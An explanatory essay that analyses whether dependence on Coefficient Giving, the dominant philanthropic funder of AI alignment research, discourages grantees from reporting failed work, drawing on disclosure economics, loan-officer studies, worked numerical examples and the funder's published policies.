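# Funder dependence and candor about failed work in AI alignment research

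## Who pays for alignment research, and what do grantees report?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes mathematical theory and experiments on existing models. Many of the researchers work at AI companies. Others work at universities, or at nonprofit organisations that have little to sell and depend on grants. Most of the philanthropic money for this work comes through Coefficient Giving, which investigates giving opportunities and recommends grants for donors to make. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

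Alignment research often fails. A technique works on a small model and breaks on a larger one, or a theoretical programme runs for years without proving its intended theorem. Knowing about these failures could at least keep other researchers from spending a year on the same idea. But the group that knows about them usually has a grant that will run out and a funder that will soon decide whether to give more. Whether relying on that funder changes what the group says about its failures depends partly on how the money reaches the group and what the funder asks it to report.

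### From donor to research group

The largest donor behind Coefficient Giving is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A grant usually begins when a staff member, called the grant investigator, identifies a group and talks to it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the group's time. The investigator then makes the case for the grant to senior staff. If they agree, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a separate legal entity, such as Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts). That entity does the legal checks and pays the grant.

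More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leadership has conditionally approved have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked for a delay or cancellation. The funding decision is therefore made inside Coefficient Giving, and fewer people now make it. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking said that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

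The donors and their adviser are also closely linked. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* records that Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of the staff, and that Moskovitz sits on both boards. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) describes a typical grant, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, of $2.16 million over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research.

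A research group that Coefficient Giving turns down cannot apply to Good Ventures instead, because Good Ventures accepts no unsolicited requests. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, across all causes, and only about $4 million of grants in other areas of interest to the foundation. Coefficient Giving also has other donors, whose share is growing. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put their contribution at over $200 million of the more than $1 billion given in 2025, or roughly a fifth. That split also covers all causes, and the split for AI may differ.

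### How much of the field's money this is

By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Calculating these sums as a share of total funding requires figures for the other funders. Manifund, a platform where people post projects and donors fund them publicly, keeps a running list. The table shows the figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026, with the four smallest funders combined.

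| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
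| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share comes to about 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Both numbers are soft.

Some money appears twice in Manifund's list, because Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is listed separately. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient Giving: he is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share one panel of evaluators. Adding those two sums to Coefficient Giving's would raise the 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

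The figure for Coefficient Giving is also uncertain. For 2025, Manifund added up two Coefficient Giving funds from a public grants database, and one of them covers global catastrophic risks in general. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its narrower category would lower its 2025 share to 69%. The database also has large gaps. For 2026, it listed about $287 million across the two funds, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August, and it lacked a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research group.

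Several of the other rows are guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an extrapolation from its remark in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Without that row, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total would be 62%.

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which is probably the largest omission. It also leaves out government money and mixed funds such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI is giving about £5.6 million (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Coefficient Giving's share of all alignment spending is therefore lower than its share of philanthropy, but these figures don't show by how much. Individual researchers have a real alternative in taking a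 job at an AI company, though that does little for the nonprofits they leave.

The share may keep falling even as the sums rise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company had pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders said they would give away 80% of their equity. Nobody yet knows how much of this will reach alignment research, or through whom. Some of it could pass through Coefficient Giving, which is recruiting donors.

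### What one group stands to lose

Field-wide averages are a poor guide to any one grantee's position. The risk a group takes by speaking frankly depends on how much of its own budget it would lose if a funder left, and on how much of that loss it could replace, which is its outside option. A group that draws 30% of its income from Coefficient Giving and could find most of it elsewhere has little to fear, even if Coefficient Giving supplies nearly all the money in the field. A group funded entirely by Coefficient Giving has a great deal to fear if no other funder would step in, however many funders the field has.

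Actual groups differ this much. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, has Coefficient Giving as its "sole funder to start", in the words of Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. FAR.AI, by contrast, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 and named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026):

- Coefficient Giving
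- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports

FAR.AI argues that a mix of funders helps it keep its research independent and withstand changes in the funding climate. This is plausible, but the claim comes from a fundraising announcement. The announcement does not say how much of the $30 million each of the five funders gave, so readers cannot tell how much FAR.AI depends on any one of them. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 awards averaged about $370,000 a project, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations that year averaged about $390,000, based on totals that Manifund collected. Unless FAR.AI received many times the usual amount from these two, most of its $30 million came from the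 other three, and possibly from just one of them.

Large groups would also find it harder to replace a major funder. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research averages about $35 million a year, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 88 of its grants in 2025. Besides Coefficient Giving, only four funders in Manifund's list expected to give $100 million or more in 2026, and none of them is easy to approach. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and has made no grant above $15 million, and Longview had no open call in November. An individual who needs $50,000 has more places to try, including BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. A large group with a strong name may attract donors who never take applications, so its alternatives could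 be better than the list suggests, but it won't know how good they are until it has to look for new funding.

### Check-in, renewal application and public write-up

Grantees give accounts of their work in different settings, and a group may be frank in one and guarded in another.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described its private check-in with grantees as an informal phone call about every six months, covering what has been working, what challenges have come up and what the grantee plans next. The practice continues, sometimes with a form in place of the call, though some of the smaller grants have no check-ins. By default, Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports. Where the law requires one, as with many grants to individuals and foreign organisations, the report may go to an intermediary such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Coefficient Giving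 tells grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that its staff typically do not see the reports this foundation collects, that the reports play no part in renewal, and that grantees should spend minimal time on them.

This arrangement saves grantees a lot of paperwork. It also means the main account of how a grant went is often a conversation that outsiders have no record of. Open Philanthropy wrote that what it learned in check-ins played "a central part" in its thinking about renewal.

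The fullest public description of a renewal application is in Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which covers a different field but which Coefficient Giving recommends as an example of how one of its teams works. The grantee submits a budget for the next two years, a list of its top accomplishments with evidence of progress towards the old grant's goals, and a list of new goals with ways to measure them. The application does not require an account of what went wrong, and its format encourages grantees to lead with their successes. A missed goal may still come to light, because grantees report against goals they set earlier and an investigator follows up with a meeting and questions. When the team decides not to renew a grant, it often funds the group for one more year at the same annual level. Coefficient Giving's AI teams may handle both renewal applications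 and the end of funding differently.

The public write-up is whatever the group chooses to publish, whether a paper, a blog post, or a postmortem (a written account of why a project fell short). Coefficient Giving's general guidance to grantees doesn't require a public write-up. By default, the funder publishes a page about each grant, but it can write this page before anyone has a result, because the page outlines the grant's purpose and the funder's reasons for making it. Grantees may also omit the funder's name from their papers, so a reader who finds a disappointing result, or finds none, may not learn who paid for the work.

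Public silence is thus weak evidence that a group hid a failure from its funder. A group could tell its investigator that a method had failed, later leave it off the list of accomplishments, and publish only the part that worked. The funder would know about the failure, but researchers elsewhere might try the same method. Conversely, a group could disclose a failure in a paper that its investigator never reads.

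### Admitting a failure, criticising a grantee, criticising the funder

What a grantee might be afraid to say also varies, and the risks differ in kind.

Grantees who admit that their work failed risk losing the renewal of their grants. But funders need this information, and a funder that practises hits-based giving (funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few great successes will make up for the rest) may not think less of a group for admitting a failure.

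Criticising another grantee threatens that grantee's renewal rather than the critic's, and the critic may even gain if the funder redirects the money. Any harm to the critic is more likely to come from colleagues, since in a small field the other group may review the critic's papers, hire from the critic's team or share an office with them. The funder also has a stake, because someone on its staff argued for the criticised grant.

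Grantees who criticise Coefficient Giving are finding fault with the people who will judge their next application. A group could hold back such criticism and still publish its negative results, so how open grantees are about their failed experiments does not show how free they feel to criticise the funder, or vice versa.

In its guidance to institutions, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that being a funder "comes with unusual challenges to gathering feedback on our work", and says it particularly values negative feedback. It offers a confidential channel through EthicsPoint, an independent organisation that reviews each complaint before passing it to staff who were not involved in the matter. The channel is for possible breaches of ethical or professional standards by Coefficient Giving's staff or by a grantee. A complaint that an investigator has backed the wrong research agenda, or that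 another group's results will not hold up, does not fit that description.

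## Why might a grantee hide a failure from a funder that accepts failure?

A grantee might hide a failure to protect its chance of renewal. When a funder decides whether to renew a grant, it has to judge how likely the team is to succeed next time, and the last result is part of the evidence. This is true even if the funder expects most of its grants to fail, as in hits-based giving, and bears no grudges.

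### What a funder learns from a failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a funder's grantees are strong teams and half are weak, and the funder can't tell which is which. Strong teams' projects succeed 30% of the time and weak teams' projects 10%. After seeing a project fail, the funder should lower its estimate of the chance that the team is strong from 50% to about 44%. If the projects were safer, so that strong teams succeeded 90% of the time and weak teams 50%, a failure should lower the estimate to about 17%.

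Hits-based giving therefore makes a failure less damaging, because a failure is weak evidence against a team when good teams usually fail too. A difference of six percentage points can still decide a renewal if the group was close to the funding cutoff. The funder only has to prefer another team that now looks slightly better, even if it has no wish to punish anyone.

Explaining a failure can also hurt a grantee more than the failure does. If a group reports that it lost eight months to a bug in its own code, the funder learns something about the group, whereas a report that a conjecture turned out to be false is mostly about the conjecture. A postmortem often needs details like the bug to help other researchers, so the more useful it is, the more it may harm the grantee.

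Some funders do judge applicants by their past results. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) lists anonymised reasons a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, gave for turning applicants down. Perhaps the most common was that the fund had supported the applicant before and found the results too mediocre to justify more money. Another applicant had produced nothing from an earlier grant, not even a negative result, and had not explained why. Applicants to this fund could therefore be turned down for showing weak results or for showing none, though the list can't show how often this happens because the grantmaker chose the examples partly for their interest.

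### Paying for bad news

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, modelled a principal who pays for a project and an agent who carries it out. The principal and agent agree on a contract, and the agent chooses high or low effort, which the principal can't see. The agent then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to the principal, who may cancel it. If the project continues, it ends in a gain or a loss, and the principal pays the agent as the contract specifies.

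If the principal never cancels the project, she can get honest reports without paying extra for them. She can pay one wage for success and a lower one for failure, whatever the agent reported, so the agent has no reason to lie. She can even act on a warning that the project may fail, for instance by licensing another firm's technology as a backup, as long as the original project still runs to its end.

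But cancelling a project takes away the agent's chance of the success wage, so an agent will give a warning that leads to cancellation only if the contract pays for it. In Levitt and Snyder's best contract, the agent earns most for a success, least for a project that continued on the agent's word and then failed, and something in between for a warning that ends the project. Suppose these wages are 100, 0 and 30. An agent who sees a 20% chance of success expects 20 from carrying on, and so does better by giving the warning and taking the 30. An agent who sees a 40% chance expects 40 and carries on.

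An agent who did little work, and whose project looks bad as a result, can also collect the payment of 30 for a warning. If the project is then cancelled, nobody sees how it would have ended, and the outcome was the principal's only evidence of effort. She therefore has to raise the success wage to keep the agent working hard.

Levitt and Snyder show that the principal does better if she commits in advance to continue some projects that she expects to lose money on. If she would gain as much from a success as she would lose from a failure, then on the merits she should cancel every project with less than a 50% chance of success. Under the best contract, she cancels only projects below a lower cutoff, such as the 30% in the example, and accepts expected losses on those between the cutoff and 50% to preserve the agent's reason to work. If she can't commit to this, she will cancel every project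 with an expected loss, which may reduce the agent's effort so much that she prefers not to seek warnings at all.

A philanthropic funder that keeps its renewal decision open until the grant ends is close to the principal who can't bind herself. Its equivalent of the 30 would be a reward that grantees get for reporting a failure but not if the funder discovers it first, such as money for a different project. (Gustavo Manso's later theory of rewarding experimentation has a similar aim.) Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team often gives departing grantees an extra year of money, which makes losing a renewal less painful and so gives grantees less to lose by being honest. But the extra money rewards honesty only if grantees who hid a failure don't get it.

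Levitt and Snyder's model has a large gap when applied to research grants because its agents differ in how hard they work but not in their ability. A warning in the model therefore reveals something about the project but never about the agent's talent. A funder could promise to pay for bad news about a project, but it would find it much harder to promise to disregard what it has learned about the researchers' ability.

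Loan officers' reports can become too optimistic when bad news reflects on their ability. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina where officers both managed lending to a set of firms and rated those firms' risk, much as a grantee both runs a project and reports on it. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year of managing it later managed 15% fewer firms. Over the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings grew more optimistic than those of other banks lending to the same firms, and became worse at predicting default. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not show this pattern. A young research group is more like a young loan officer, since each result makes up a large part of its record.

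### How alternatives change the choice

How much losing a renewal hurts a group depends on what other funding it can get. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration.

A group's method has failed and its grant is about to end. If the group hides the failure, the funder renews the grant with probability 0.7. If the group discloses it, the probability is 0.5. A group that loses its grant finds an equal one elsewhere with probability r. The group also puts some value on candor, because it wants to help colleagues or dislikes misleading people, and this is worth a tenth of the grant to it. Counting the grant as 1, the group can expect:

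- 0.7 + 0.3r if it hides the failure
- 0.5 + 0.5r + 0.1 if it discloses the failure

Disclosure costs the group 0.2(1 − r) in expected funding and gains it 0.1, so the group discloses only if r exceeds one half.

| Chance of replacing a lost grant (r) | Expected funding lost by disclosing | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | hides |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | hides |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | indifferent |
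| 0.75 | 0.05 | discloses |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | discloses |

For a $2 million grant, a group with no way to replace it gives up $400,000 in expected funding by being honest about a failure. A group with a 75% chance of replacing the grant gives up $100,000.

The group's expected loss from disclosing a failure is the funder's penalty for failure (the 0.2) multiplied by how much the group needs this funder (the 1 − r), so reducing either one helps. If the funder reduced its penalty to less than 0.1, the group would disclose even if it had no other funder to turn to. A dominant funder that penalizes failure only slightly could therefore get honest reports from grantees who depend on it completely, but they would have to believe that the penalty is small, because they decide based on the penalty they expect.

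A dominant funder lowers r because it controls most of the money that could replace its grant. The effect is strongest for large groups, which have the fewest alternative funders.

Adding funders raises r only if they decide independently. Suppose a group that has lost its grant can approach four other funders, each with a 20% chance of agreeing to support it. If they decide independently, the group has a 59% chance of finding at least one, which is high enough in the example for it to disclose its failure. If the last three copy whatever the first decides, the chance is only 20% and the group hides its failure.

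Funders have sensible reasons to copy each other's decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker described an application that another funder had already rejected. The grantmaker asked why and heard of serious problems with the project leader's competence. However, some donors told a colleague of the grantmaker that they had funded projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would do so, when the fund had already rejected some of them. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* also includes a warning that closely coordinated funders may make the same mistakes. Still, funders often did not ask about earlier rejections, and many of the rejected projects on the list later found money elsewhere.

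Copying discourages candor further if other funders hear about a grantee's failure. The example has assumed that other funders treat the group the same whether or not it disclosed. Suppose instead a group with a hidden failure can replace its grant with probability 0.8, but disclosure reduces this to 0.6 because funders talk to each other. Hiding is then worth 0.94 and disclosing 0.90, so the group hides its failure even though both probabilities are above one half.

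### Why silence should look suspicious

There is a good argument that hiding a failure shouldn't work, because a sensible funder would notice what was missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, since that brings the highest price. Buyers can then work out that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down until buyers assume that a silent seller has an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them.

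Applied to grants, the argument is that a group with modest results will report them so that the funder does not mistake it for a group with none. A group whose method failed after careful work will also report that, so that the funder does not suspect it of wasting the money. Staying silent would then give a group no better chance of renewal than disclosing, so the 0.7 in the example could not last.

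The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumes buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A funder usually can't check this, because a research group that reports nothing may have nothing to report yet.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is an early study of why managers stay silent, and later work on investors who don't know what a manager knows builds on it. In *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, Shin (2006) models a firm that resembles a research group with several projects. The manager has learned how some projects turned out but not others, and can withhold results but not invent them. Full disclosure can't last, because if investors took every report as complete, the manager could leave out the failures and investors would count them as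 unfinished. Shin concentrates on the simplest stable pattern, in which the manager shows every success and hides every failure.

Investors who understand this mark down the projects they hear nothing about, but not to zero. Let s be the chance that a project succeeds and k the chance that the manager already knows the result. The chance that an unreported project will turn out a success is then

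s(1 − k) / (1 − sk).

With s at 30% and k at 50%, this comes to about 18%. A grantee gains by hiding a failure because the failed project still appears to have an 18% chance of success. A project that really is unfinished has a 30% chance but also appears to have 18%, so groups with nothing to hide look less promising than they are. If k rises to 90%, the figure drops to about 4% and the grantee gains almost nothing by hiding a failure.

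In alignment research, k may stay low for a long time. An experiment with a fixed end date should have a result by then, and a funder can ask for it. But a theoretical programme can remain unfinished for years, and its researchers may honestly disagree about whether it has failed.

A grantee may also leave out failures because the funder has limited attention. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts about a product, the salesman will present the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one presented. A renewal application that asks for a list of top accomplishments is similar. The funder can reasonably infer that everything left off the list was less impressive, but it can't infer which methods the group tried and abandoned, information that other researchers would want.

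People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), one player knew a fact and chose whether to reveal it to another. The players who knew the fact revealed good news and held back bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Professional grantmakers may do better, but their feedback is slow, and a funder that renews a grant after an unreported failure may never find out about it.

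Some omissions are easy for a funder to notice. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected the applicant who had shown no results and given no explanation, roughly as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. A group that reports real successes but leaves out a few failures is much harder to catch.

### When the funder already knows

A grantee gains nothing by hiding a failure that the funder will learn of anyway. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who may or may not know whether a firm has received information, and showed that the firm discloses more as investors become more likely to know.

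The same effect appeared in real careers at the Argentine bank. Its policy was to move firms to a new loan officer after about three years, and the new officer had no reason to protect the old ratings. As the handover approached, officers reported more bad news and their ratings became accurate again. Hertzberg and colleagues found that an officer's career suffered two to four times as much when a successor exposed the bad news as when the officer reported it first.

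The worked example can include the risk of being caught. Suppose a group caught hiding a failure has only a 0.2 chance of renewal. Being caught then lowers its chance of renewal by 0.5, which is 2.5 times the 0.2 reduction from disclosure. For a group with no alternative funder, disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery passes one in five. Above two in five, disclosure brings in more money than hiding, so even a group that places no value on candor does better to disclose. Dependence then favours honesty, because the group with the fewest alternatives has the most to lose if the funder catches it.

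A dominant funder may be well placed to discover a hidden failure. An investigator whose grant pays most of a group's costs has reason to talk to the group's staff, read its drafts and ask other researchers about it, while a donor who covers 5% may read one summary a year. But an investigator with many grants has little time for any of them. Levitt and Snyder suggest that a busy principal has the advantage that an agent can trust her not to interfere. She is also less likely to discover what the agent left out.

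Research failures may be harder to pin on anyone than bad loans. *Costs of Job Rotation* (2021), another study of loan officers, argues that handing work to a successor can backfire when the information is soft, meaning nobody can verify it. The employer then can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame, and both may work less hard. Similarly, an investigator who learns that a method doesn't work may be unable to tell whether the group has known for a year or has only just found out.

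A group that is completely honest with its funder may still not publish its failure. Once it has told its grant investigator, publishing doesn't further improve its chance of renewal, but does inform other funders, possible recruits and rival groups. Suppose the group has a 0.5 chance of renewal after disclosing privately, and publishing would reduce its chance of replacing a lost grant from 0.6 to 0.2. Publishing would then lower its expected funding by 0.2 of a grant, twice the value it places on candor, so it doesn't publish.

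A group with only one possible funder can't lose other funding options by publishing a failure. Once that funder knows about the failure, the group may be freer to publish than one with several possible donors. It still has to spend time on the write-up, and it may worry about embarrassing the investigator who argued for the grant.

The funder could publish a grantee's failure itself, but it has reasons not to. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker said the fund rarely published its reasons for rejecting applications because they can rest on private information, they take time to write up, and publishing them could discourage promising applicants or lead other funders to copy the decision. These concerns apply equally to a failure that a grantee has admitted in confidence.

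## What have the funders said about failure, and what do they reward?

In 2012, Open Philanthropy was still GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, but it already accepted failed projects in principle. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Accountability in Philanthropy* that GiveWell Labs was willing to fund a project that might fail, on the condition that it could recognise the failure, discuss it publicly and learn from it. Over the next six years, the funder accepted failure more strongly and mostly stopped attaching this condition.

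### From public discussion to private calls

In 2012 Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, complained that most of the other funders he had talked to seemed to have no clear idea of their own track records. He said that even if they learned privately from their failures, they could not learn from each other's. GiveWell, by contrast, was publishing regular updates on VillageReach, the charity to which it had directed the most money in 2010. VillageReach had paid for a project in the hope that the government would take it over, but this had not worked out. Karnofsky said the updates on GiveWell's charities contained a fair amount of bad news. He also wanted each project to start with a plan for judging it.

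In its 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy went much further in accepting failure. It would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible benefit was large enough. It valued a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It recommended giving strong leaders money with few or no conditions. It also warned that staff might avoid a good grant that would be hard to defend in public, so it had begun having other staff write the public explanation after the decision.

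The essay still called openness a core value. For a given grant decision, Open Philanthropy aimed to share the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process it had followed and how a reader might check its thinking. The essay made no similar commitment to report how the grant turned out, which had been the point of the 2012 condition.

Later that year, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. The explanations had become time-consuming. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined the case. General readers rarely sent useful criticism, and he worried that they would misinterpret what they read in some areas, including AI. Open Philanthropy kept its grants database, its annual reviews and a page of notable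 lessons, and planned to keep describing many grants in detail. Karnofsky still hoped that philanthropists would discuss their mistakes publicly.

Open Philanthropy had expected to review each grant's performance in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it no longer planned to, because tracking individual grants closely had not proved very informative. Informal check-in calls replaced the reviews. After each call, staff recorded any "updates" (news that raised or lowered their expectations of the grant), "lessons" (changes to their ideas about how to give) and "impact" (major milestones that had probably made the world better or worse). They planned to prioritize publishing especially informative cases, such as unusually clear or large lessons.

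This reasoning makes more sense for the funder than for the field it funds. Davis pointed out that a funder shouldn't necessarily change how it gives when a grant with a 50% chance of working fails. But another research group about to try the same method would learn a great deal from that failure. Open Philanthropy was choosing what to publish partly by what would help new philanthropists, who would learn very little from most failed alignment experiments.

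### Six grants and their renewals

Davis wrote that grantees in fields like science often do roughly what they promised and still miss the outcome they wanted, and that this is "fine and exactly what we expect". But what Open Philanthropy heard in check-in calls was also central to whether it renewed a grant. Davis's post gives both the news from the check-in and the decision that followed for six grantees.

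| Grantee | News at the check-in | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fed Up, a campaign on US monetary policy | Partnerships in all 12 cities with Federal Reserve Banks, meetings with 10 of the 12 regional presidents | Renewed |
| Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | Report with 33 recommendations, generally well received in government | Renewed |
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | No major updates | Renewed |
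| Greater Greater Washington | No major updates | Renewed |
| Niskanen Center | No major updates | Renewed |
| Protect the People | Helped 58 Haitian farmers, against a goal of 150 | Not renewed |

Protect the People was helping Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. Open Philanthropy learned that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than it had expected, and that the visa process had too many bureaucratic problems to support a lasting flow of workers. These were the main reasons it decided not to renew its grant.

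The results made a second grant look like a worse bet than the first, though Davis did not fault how Protect the People had run the programme. The calls were meant to show where more money would help, so it would have been odd for Open Philanthropy to ignore the results.

Davis explained that the three uneventful check-ins did not count against the grantees, because groups doing advocacy or building up a field rarely succeed or fail clearly within one grant. Much theoretical alignment research also rarely succeeds or fails clearly in that time. A grantee who read the post in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that having little to report was safer than having a clear shortfall to report, though six grants that Open Philanthropy picked as illustrations can't establish a rule.

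Davis added in a footnote that, after the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers, one more than the number of farmers the programme had helped in 2016. The benefit may therefore have outlasted the funding, and a grantee who resists calling a project a failure when the grant runs out may sometimes be right. Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for publishing evidence against its own decision.

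In the renewal process that Davis described, grant investigators score the predictions they made at the time of the original grant and try to answer the questions they raised then. Because they start from their own record, grantees can't as easily hide a missed goal by leaving it off a list. How well this works depends on how specific the predictions were. For example, "The group will publish a paper on this method" is easy to score, but a group could satisfy it without mentioning two other methods it abandoned.

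### How a good track record pays

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the page that now explains the policy, draws on the 2016 essay and keeps its example about preventing deaths, but is more cautious. In 2016 Open Philanthropy suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates tend to be too optimistic, and considers this a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs it can assess.

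The page lists a principle about track records that the 2016 essay did not. Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that "past performance predicts future results", so it looks for people with excellent records of execution or insight, even if their approach is unproven.

This is hard to combine with a preference for long shots. If a team takes on three projects in a row, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 73%, so a team that does what a hits-based funder wants will usually have no successes. It could still have a good record of execution or insight, and Coefficient Giving's wording allows for that. But the grant investigator can't tell a good team with bad luck from a weak team without knowing why the projects failed. A team that tested its idea well and stopped at the right time can therefore benefit from explaining the failure frankly.

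Track records now also affect the size of renewals. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described renewals as specially focused on "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers". For example, Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. This was more than double what it had given Epoch over the previous four years, and raised Epoch's average annual funding from this source to more than two and a half times the earlier level.

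With increases like this available, a group can lose a lot by admitting a failure even if its existing grant is safe. Suppose a funder will renew a group's grant at $5 million a year if its work looks average, but raise it to $13 million if its work looks excellent. A candid report that makes excellent work look average then costs the group $8 million a year. A promise to tolerate failure does little to prevent this, because the funder can give more money to the groups that impress it most, as most people would want, without punishing anyone.

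It is less clear whether a group can keep a failure from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, which leaves less time to ask what a group has left out. However, its recruitment post lists special access to private information about grantees and their impact as one of its advantages. In the comments, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentioned having specific, discouraging information about some of the groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recently supported. Another commenter replied that it would be useful to share such information with the other fund. Evidently, the dominant funder can learn of bad news that smaller funders don't hear.

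### Which disappointments have names

Coefficient Giving does list some disappointments on its page about hits-based giving:

- Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technology that could suppress malaria, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives.
- Its grantees' advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 had early momentum, but most of the proposed government funding never came.
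- Many of its science grants produced finished research that did not materially advance the field, and other projects stalled.

The list of failures contains no AI safety grant and names no grantees. The successes on the same page are more specific and include David Baker's protein design laboratory and two animal welfare groups, The Humane League and Mercy for Animals. They don't include an AI safety grant either, so the absence of one from the failures may not mean much.

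Other documents do praise AI safety grants. Berger described how Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that grew into MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. In its update on scaling up, Coefficient Giving praised Redwood Research for pioneering important research agendas. Berger also admitted that the technical AI safety team had started slowly, and Favaloro, a grantmaker on that team, had earlier written that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back its giving. This self-criticism is about how much money went out, and none of these documents names an AI safety grant that failed.

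A commenter on the recruitment post wrote that the grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight and that public reflection on what went wrong would be better than hiring more people. But that would be a failure in the funder's judgement of an organisation, and an account of it might not cover research methods that didn't work.

Coefficient Giving may have good reasons for not naming any failures in alignment research. It may consider the older grants unfinished, since the work was meant to produce results over decades. It may also want to protect grantees in a small field, where readers could guess who was meant. But it could describe its disappointments in AI safety in general terms, as it does for science. A grantee can't learn much about the penalty for disclosing a failure from a general statement that failure is acceptable. One public example of a group that reported a failed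 alignment project and still got its next grant would probably be more convincing.

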